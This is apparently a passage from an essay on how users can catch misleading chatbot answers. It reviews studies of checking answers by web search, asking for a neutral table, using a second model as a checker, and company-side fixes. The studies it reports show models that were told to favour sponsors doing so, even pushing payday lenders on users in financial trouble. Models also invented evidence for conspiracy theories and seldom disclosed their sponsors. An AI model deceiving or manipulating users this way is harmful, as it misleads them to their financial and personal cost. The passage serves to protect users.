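A user can also check a chatbot's answer against other sources. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six factual questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the page and a button that opened a web search. Half of the answers each person saw were wrong. A browser extension recorded which sites the participants visited.

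Most participants visited sources other than AI tools either for all six questions (82 people) or for none (63). Those who trusted chatbots more were less likely to visit these sources (p < .001), but whether the answer was wrong made no detectable difference (p = .92). Participants who used these sources were no more accurate, perhaps because the researchers had chosen questions on which sources conflicted. More people agreed with the chatbot's wrong answers when it used emojis and a friendly tone (p = .03).

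The answers in this experiment were false, so a search could have contradicted them. If Maria looked up the running time, the cold starts and the price, she would find the chatbot was right about all three. She might come across the danger by accident, but checking the answer sentence by sentence wouldn't lead her to it. Web search would probably help less against an answer that misleads only by omission than this experiment suggests.

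### Asking for a table

The most successful remedy in these studies is a short request that users can add to the end of their message. Maier and colleagues added one and counted how often each model still recommended the sponsored flight.

| What the user adds | Ten downloadable models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
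| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The table may explain only part of the improvement, because that request also told the model to choose by price. Asking for the cheapest acceptable flight without a table worked nearly as well on the downloadable models. This makes the remedy less useful for someone who cares about more than price. The models were also given the complete list of flights and prices. A table of generators would show the danger only if it had a column for where each one can safely run, and Maria would have to ask for that column or hope the chatbot included it.

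Maier and colleagues tested models without human users, so they don't show how many people would think to add such a request. They conclude that teaching people to add one would be cheap and effective, but they make an exception for harmful products. Someone who urgently needs money is in a poor position to compare offers, and when the user described money troubles and the sponsors were payday lenders, the two OpenAI models promoted a lender in all 200 trials. The other models did so in 958 out of 1,000.

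### A second model as a checker

Users could also ask another model to look for what is missing, but the evidence from medical notes is discouraging. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested models that evaluate AI-written clinical notes, using a score on which guessing gives 0.5. One model scored 0.89 on problems with the content that was present, but about 0.5 on omissions. When the researchers told it to report omissions, its score on them rose to 0.56. When given one note at a time, it caught a quarter of the omissions with this instruction and 13 percent without it. Three other changes, including asking the model eight times instead of once, brought the score for omissions to 0.63 at most.

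The checker can confirm what an answer says much more easily than it can identify what the answer should have included. A second neighbour would have the same difficulty if Maria asked them about Paul's report on her windows. Checkers may do better with products, because published reviews often mention a product's main drawbacks, but the clinical results are a good reason not to treat "no problems found" as evidence that an answer is complete.

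### What companies can change

Companies control the instructions, so they can intervene before a user sees a response. Telling GPT-4o to consider only the customer's interests reduced its sponsored recommendations from 45 to 26 percent, but a user's request for a table improved results much more. Instructing the model to use accurate arguments worked better in the conspiracy experiments, though it could still mislead people to some extent.

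Training may do more to prevent deception. In their fourth study, Costello and colleagues told four newer models to promote conspiracy theories and let them invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in most conversations despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points. A company can evidently build a model that resists this use. The same model might still leave out drawbacks of a sponsored product, which is a less obvious kind of deception. GPT-5.1 seldom disclosed its sponsors in the flight experiment.

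### The cost of doubting honest answers

Any remedy that makes people more suspicious also affects how they receive honest answers. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) cites an experiment by Qin and colleagues in which an advertising label on a product that users had asked for made them trust the AI less, because the AI seemed less neutral. Companies may therefore lose trust by disclosing their sponsors, which gives them a reason to prefer less visible promotion.

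In the web-search experiment, participants who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot did better when its answer was wrong but worse when it was right. Across all the questions, such doubts were associated with slightly lower accuracy (p = .03), even though half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. The participants rated the difficulty after answering, so the doubts may not have caused their mistakes. But if doubt didn't help here, it would probably reduce accuracy more with a chatbot that is usually right.

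A follow-up question is an easier precaution, since the user can ask it without rejecting the first answer. Whether to ask depends much more on the stakes than on how suspicious the user is. If Maria fully trusts the chatbot, there is still a one in nine chance that all three generators are faulty, so she should ask again if a mistake would be more than nine times as bad as the trouble of asking. If she allows a 5 percent chance that the chatbot would conceal a fault, the threshold is eight times. Even if she were certain that it would, the threshold would be three times. Asking takes her a few seconds, and a bad generator could cost her hundreds of dollars, so she should ask in all three cases.
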